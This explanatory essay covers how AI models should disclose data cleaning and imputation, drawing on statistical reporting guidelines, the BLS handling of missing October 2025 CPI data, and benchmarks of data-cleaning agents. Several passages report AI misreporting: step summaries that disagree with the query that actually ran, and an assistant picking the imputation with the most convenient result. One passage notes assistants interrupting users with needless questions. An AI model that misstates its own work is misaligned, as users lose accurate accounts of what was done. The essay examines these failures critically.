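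The assistant also reports a change only after deciding to make it. A user who skims the reply and opens the table will work with the altered values, so the table itself has to mark them.

The third position is that the assistant should propose changes and wait for approval. This lets the user supply information that isn't in the file, such as who typed "80k" and why. However, approving 300 salaries one by one would take two and a half hours at half a minute each, although two questions, one about "80k" and one about the blanks, would take a minute. When an agent works overnight, nobody is available to answer. Assistants can also interrupt users with unnecessary questions, as the small model in the mutual-fund experiments often did when the data was already clear.

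### Suggestions that the user can ignore

In *Auto-Fill*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) try to make approval less tiresome by suggesting fewer and better values. Their spreadsheet tool shows each proposed value on a card beside the table, with one button to apply it and another to ignore it. The cell stays empty until the user chooses.

A suggestion can be justified by a known fact, such as the missing winner in a table of Super Bowl results, or by a calculation. In a table of election results by county, one candidate's share is missing and the others are 36.05%, 28.66% and 1.10%, so the missing share must be 34.19%. Auto-Fill uses three small language models, one each for factual knowledge, reasoning and writing code. It suggests the answer with the highest confidence score, or nothing if no score is high enough.

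Liu and colleagues let the user set a minimum precision, which is the share of suggestions that are exactly right. The tool should then achieve the highest recall it can, which is the share of all missing cells that it fills correctly. For example, if 100 cells are missing, the minimum is 95% and the tool makes 40 suggestions, at least 38 should be right, and the other 60 cells stay empty. On 2,200 real tables, Auto-Fill was more accurate than o3-pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1, at less than 1% of their cost.

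The tool counts a value as correct only if it matches exactly, so 98 is wrong if the true value is 100. That suits a spreadsheet in which someone will look up a single cell, whereas statistical imputation aims to get the column right as a whole. In the staff list, everyone in Office A with a recorded salary earns 40,000, so a confident suggestion would be reasonable. In a company where pay varies, no tool could predict most salaries exactly. A tool like this should leave them blank, and the user would need another way to deal with the gaps.

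An assistant can use each of the three positions for different changes. It can make repairs that the file itself settles and report them by rule. If filling a gap requires an estimate, it can leave the gap open and say how much the gap could affect the result. It should ask when the result depends heavily on the user's reply, or before it overwrites the only copy of a file. With the pay range assumed earlier, the 50 blanks leave the company average uncertain by only 2,000, which is hardly enough to justify interrupting the user. If all 300 salaries were missing, the uncertainty would be 12,000, and a question would be worthwhile.

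### What statisticians expect

Researchers have had rules for this kind of reporting for many years. STROBE (Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology) is a checklist for medical studies that observe people without assigning them a treatment. *Global research trends, reporting and handling of missing data in observational studies* (2026), a review of diabetes research, lists the items that concern missing data. Authors should report:

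- how many people were in the study at each stage, and why some did not take part
- how many values are missing for each variable of interest
- how they dealt with the missing values
- any sensitivity analyses, which repeat a calculation under different assumptions.

These items don't forbid filling gaps or leaving people out. Statisticians accept imputation if the analyst discloses it and the method fits the reason for the gaps. For example, multiple imputation suits values that are missing at random. *Framework for the treatment and reporting of missing data in observational studies* (Lee, Tilling and colleagues, 2021) covers both choosing a method and reporting it.

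Other guidelines extend the duty from missing values to cleaning in general. *The REporting of studies Conducted using Observational Routinely-collected health Data (RECORD) Statement* adds 13 items to STROBE for research that reuses records such as hospital files, and one of them asks authors to describe their cleaning methods. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, a later version for research on medicines, explains that this matters because working out from prescriptions when a patient was taking a drug requires a series of assumptions, which authors typically don't disclose. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* asks researchers to report how they cleaned, harmonised and linked their data.

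A good report of data cleaning can be short. *RE-AIM evaluation of the national scale-up of community-based index case HIV testing* (2026), a study from Guinea, describes its cleaning in one paragraph. The researchers flagged impossible records instead of correcting them automatically, and they kept the original values in an audit trail. They left four grouped records out of one analysis because more people were recorded as linked to care than as having tested positive. They also rejected a yearly estimate of test uptake above 1,000%.

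Many researchers don't meet this standard. *A review of the reporting and handling of missing data* (2012) examined 82 large studies that followed people over time, published between 2000 and 2009. Only three fully followed the STROBE checklist's recommendations for reporting who took part at each stage and why others didn't. Most of the papers predate the checklist, which appeared in 2007, but only one of the nine later papers complied. An assistant that learned from published research would have seen many examples of poor reporting. Undisclosed repairs can still have severe consequences. One journal retracted an economist's paper after he filled gaps with Excel's autofill.

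### The price index with a missing month

A recent case shows what readers can do when an organisation discloses its imputation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics couldn't collect October 2025 prices for the Consumer Price Index (CPI) because the federal government was shut down from 1 October to 12 November. Its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains what it did instead.

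The Bureau's standard method estimates a missing price from the price changes of similar items in the same month. In October there were no survey prices to use, so the Bureau turned to the method's last resort, copying the most recent known price, which for goods and services was September's. Its published tables show a dash for October, with a footnote giving the reason, so that readers wouldn't mistake the copied prices for collected ones.

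For most goods and services, copying moved price changes from one month to another. The Bureau compared November's prices with the copied September ones, so two months of change appeared in one month, but November's index level was right.

The Bureau divides its sample of rented homes into six groups and surveys each group every six months. Each month it takes the sixth root of one group's six-month rent change to get an average monthly change. The Bureau had last surveyed the October group in April, so it copied April's rents into October. That made the six-month change zero, and the rent index did not change. The Bureau then calculated November's index from October's, so the missing increase kept the index too low until the Bureau surveyed the October group again in April 2026.

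The calculation caught up in April. If rents in the group rose 3% over the year, the usual six-month calculation would have given an increase of about 0.25% for the month. The April calculation took the sixth root of a twelve-month change, which is about 0.49%, and so restored the lost month.

The Bureau also said that copying old prices tends to understate inflation when prices are rising. Economists used this information on the day of the November release, telling Fortune (2025) that the copied prices explained the strangely low figure for housing, which makes up more than 40% of the index without food and energy. The published inflation rate was 2.7%, against forecasts of 3.1%. The Washington Times (2025) quoted John Williams, president of the New York Federal Reserve, who thought the distortions had lowered the rate by about a tenth of a percentage point.

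Other institutions published corrections of their own. The Cleveland Fed's *Methodological Approach to Interpolating Missing October 2025 CPI Data* (2025) splits the two-month change evenly between October and November:

monthly change = (November index / September index)^(1/2) − 1

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, October and November 2025* (2026) uses a similar method for a different measure of inflation. It sets October's price at the geometric mean of September's and November's, and a technical note explains this. The note was useful to two economists at the New York Fed, who left the October values out of their model in Liberty Street Economics' *Seeing Through the Shutdown's Missing Inflation Data* (2026) because those values were interpolated. They also ran the model without November's data and concluded that the November figures were unusually low.

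Splitting the change evenly doesn't correct the rent index, because November's rent index was too low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measured that error in a May 2026 article by comparing the published index with the results of four other ways of filling the gap.

| 12-month change in rents | Published | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3.40% | 3.40% |
| November 2025 | 2.96% | 3.21% to 3.50% |
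| March 2026 | 2.56% | 2.81% to 3.11% |
| April 2026 | 2.79% | 2.79% to 2.81% |

Methods that relied on the months next to October, when rents were rising slowly, produced the smallest corrections, and methods that used trends since 2021 produced the largest. By April all the methods agreed, as the Bureau had predicted.

The Bureau's disclosure was better than its choice of method, since its own article calls unchanged prices in October an unlikely economic reality. It defended the choice partly by arguing that a new method adopted at the last minute could have looked like manipulation. The same concern applies to an assistant that tries several ways of filling a gap and reports the one with the most convenient result. Disclosure helps only people who read it and can act on it. The Bureau's readers included central banks with their own models, but someone with a staff list needs the assistant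 to work out the alternative answers.

### How well do cautious designs work?

Fadlallah tested whether an assistant cleans data better when it has more tools and stricter rules. The test used seven set-ups and three datasets: German credit applications, patient records and readings from radiation sensors. Each set-up ran three times on each original dataset and three times on a copy with planted errors, for 126 runs in total. Each copy had 30 to 33 errors, such as missing values, wrong types, impossible numbers and duplicate rows, and five unusual but valid values.

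One set-up was an ordinary program, with no language model, that counted missing values, looked for duplicates and checked types and ranges. The other six used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall in finding faults.

| Set-up | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 0.687 | 0.484 | 0.561 |
| Model with column information and up to 10 sample rows | 0.074 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
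| Model with summary statistics | 0.727 | 0.200 | 0.307 |
| The same, plus checks in Python | 0.884 | 0.267 | 0.402 |
| The same, plus reference documents | 0.928 | 0.277 | 0.407 |
| The same, plus ranking of those sources | 0.804 | 0.264 | 0.376 |
| The same, plus a cautious repair policy | 0.885 | 0.302 | 0.421 |

The rule-based program found the most faults. It was also much faster, taking less than a tenth of a second on the original data, while the most elaborate set-up took over two minutes. The model that saw only column information and sample rows was wrong about nearly everything it reported. The other five model set-ups were usually right when they reported a fault, but they missed about 70% or more of the faults.

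Faults were much easier to find than to correct. Only one set-up proposed the right value, and it did so in less than 3% of the relevant cases. The rule-based program aimed 77% of its repairs at cells that needed one, but it never supplied the known correct value. Another 17% of its repairs were for faults that Fadlallah had not planted. The most cautious set-up repaired nothing in the runs with planted faults, so it did no damage. But the set-up without the cautious policy made no harmful repairs either, so the policy doesn't explain the lack of damage.

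The comparison somewhat favours the program, because simple rules can detect many of the planted faults and the model saw at most 10 sample rows. Fadlallah also tested only one small model, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. But a rule-based check takes almost no computing time, so an assistant could run it on every file, whatever model it uses.

Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, examined whether assistants omit warnings because they can't spot a problem or because nothing prompts them to look. Their tasks used real data, including river measurements, loan records and food inspections, with known hazards such as incomplete coverage. They scored whether the data was correct separately from whether the answer mentioned the hazards. On its own, Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned 74% of the scored hazards.

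They then put the same model through four stages called Plan, Run, Verify and Resolve. First, the model listed its goals, the likely input files and the points its answer should cover. After doing the work, it checked the answer and either tried again or referred the task to a person. The share of hazards it mentioned rose to 90%, compared with 85% for the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the stages. For hazards that the prompt hadn't named, the rate rose from 57% to 74%. Planning raised the overall task score much more than the final check, which accounted for only about 6% of the gain. Part of the gain was unrelated to data, because the new procedure also accepted answers in a slightly wrong format.

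Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that silent failure depends largely on what the assistant's procedure requires. This holds only for problems that a model can notice. In the earlier experiments with failing tools, telling agents to report unavailable data made no difference when half the rows had disappeared unnoticed. Models' ability to notice problems also varied in Chen and Arifuzzaman's own tests. Without the four stages, both Claude models nearly always mentioned that units needed converting, but they nearly always missed mismatches between the documentation and the file's format. Two weaker models gained nothing from the procedure. The scoring relied on keywords, so it could have missed warnings that used unexpected words.

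A warning is useful only if it matches what the program did. Dutta and Moharir propose that an assistant write an "execution contract" for each request. It lists which records the calculation covers, which filters apply, how the tables join and how the assistant will work out the result. Software can then compare the contract with the query that ran and block the answer if they differ.

In a test of Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 database questions, between 46% and 59% of the correct answers came from queries that failed the checks, depending on the prompt, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the method was correct. These percentages are rough because each is based on 20 to 24 correct answers, and the checker sometimes rejected valid queries that were written differently from the reference.

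They also found that when the model first summarised the steps in plain language, 83 of its 100 queries ran, but the answer, the query and the summary agreed in only 67 cases. An assistant's account of its steps can therefore be wrong even when the program works. Their check also doesn't test whether the data is complete. A contract that says "average the salary column" matches a query that averages only 700 of 1,000 salaries.

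### A change record for the staff list

A change record accounts for every row and every altered cell. For the staff list, the assistant works on a copy and leaves the source file unchanged. It keeps the original salary column and adds two more, one for the number it uses and one for a flag.

| Office | Salary as received | Salary used | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40000 | 40,000 | recorded |
| A | blank | blank | missing |
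| B | 80000 | 80,000 | recorded |
| B | 80k | 80,000 | converted |

As with the flags in the census files, anyone can filter on these flags and reverse a decision. The record is a short table.

| Entry | Count | Rule or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rows in the source file | 1,000 | |
| Rows used in the average | 950 | |
| Rows excluded, salary blank in the source | 50 | All in Office A |
| Rows excluded, salary present but unreadable | 0 | |
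| Cells converted | 250 | "80k" read as 80,000, all in Office B |
| Cells filled with an estimate | 0 | |

The rows used and the rows excluded must add up to the rows in the source file, and here 950 + 50 = 1,000. But the total would also be correct if a program turned every "80k" into a missing value, using 700 rows and excluding 300. The reasons for exclusion would show the mistake, because 250 of the excluded rows would be listed as having salaries that were present but unreadable. The assistant must get each reason from the original cell, since after the conversion a lost "80k" looks the same as a cell that was always blank. A program should produce these counts by comparing the source file with the copy, because a model that writes them from memory may get them wrong.

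The remaining choice is how to treat the 50 blanks, so the record gives the answer for each treatment that someone could reasonably defend.

| Treatment of the 50 blanks | Company average | Pay gap between offices |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 61,053 | 40,000 |
| Assume the recorded average for Office A | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Assume any pay from 40,000 to 80,000 | 60,000 to 62,000 | 36,000 to 40,000 |

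Treating "80k" as missing isn't in the table, because nobody could defend it when the meaning is plain. The reply to the user can be much shorter than the record:

> The average salary is 61,053 for the 950 people whose pay is in the file. Another 50 people, all in Office A, have no salary recorded. If they earn the same as their colleagues there, the company average is 60,000. I read 250 entries of "80k" as 80,000. I left the source file unchanged and attached a full record of the changes.

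The user can correct either assumption in one sentence. If the user had asked for a cleaned file instead of an average, the assistant would keep the same record and leave the blanks unfilled until the user chose how to treat them.

Invented labels need a different entry. If the assistant sorted job descriptions into departments, it should record the model's name, the definition of each department and the number of people in it. It should also disclose that a model chose the labels, so that nobody mistakes them for the company's own categories. It should keep the descriptions next to the labels so that a user can label a random sample by hand and estimate the error rates.

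### What a change record can't show

The record shows how many values are blank but not why. The 50 people in Office A might be new staff whose forms are late, or managers who earn 70,000 and asked the clerk to leave their pay out. *Handling of Missing Outcome Data in Traumatic Brain Injury Research*, a review of medical studies, notes that no statistical test alone can identify values that are missing not at random. Identifying them also requires knowing how the data came about, which the user is more likely to know than the assistant.

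A record also lists only the faults that the assistant dealt with, so a missed error leaves no entry. In Fadlallah's test, even the best set-up missed about half of the planted errors. If a clerk had typed a salary of 40,000 as 48,000 and the assistant missed it, the cell would still carry the flag "recorded".

The record also cannot show anything that happened before the user uploaded the file. If an earlier export had cut the staff list off at row 1,000, the record would still start with 1,000 rows and every sum would balance.
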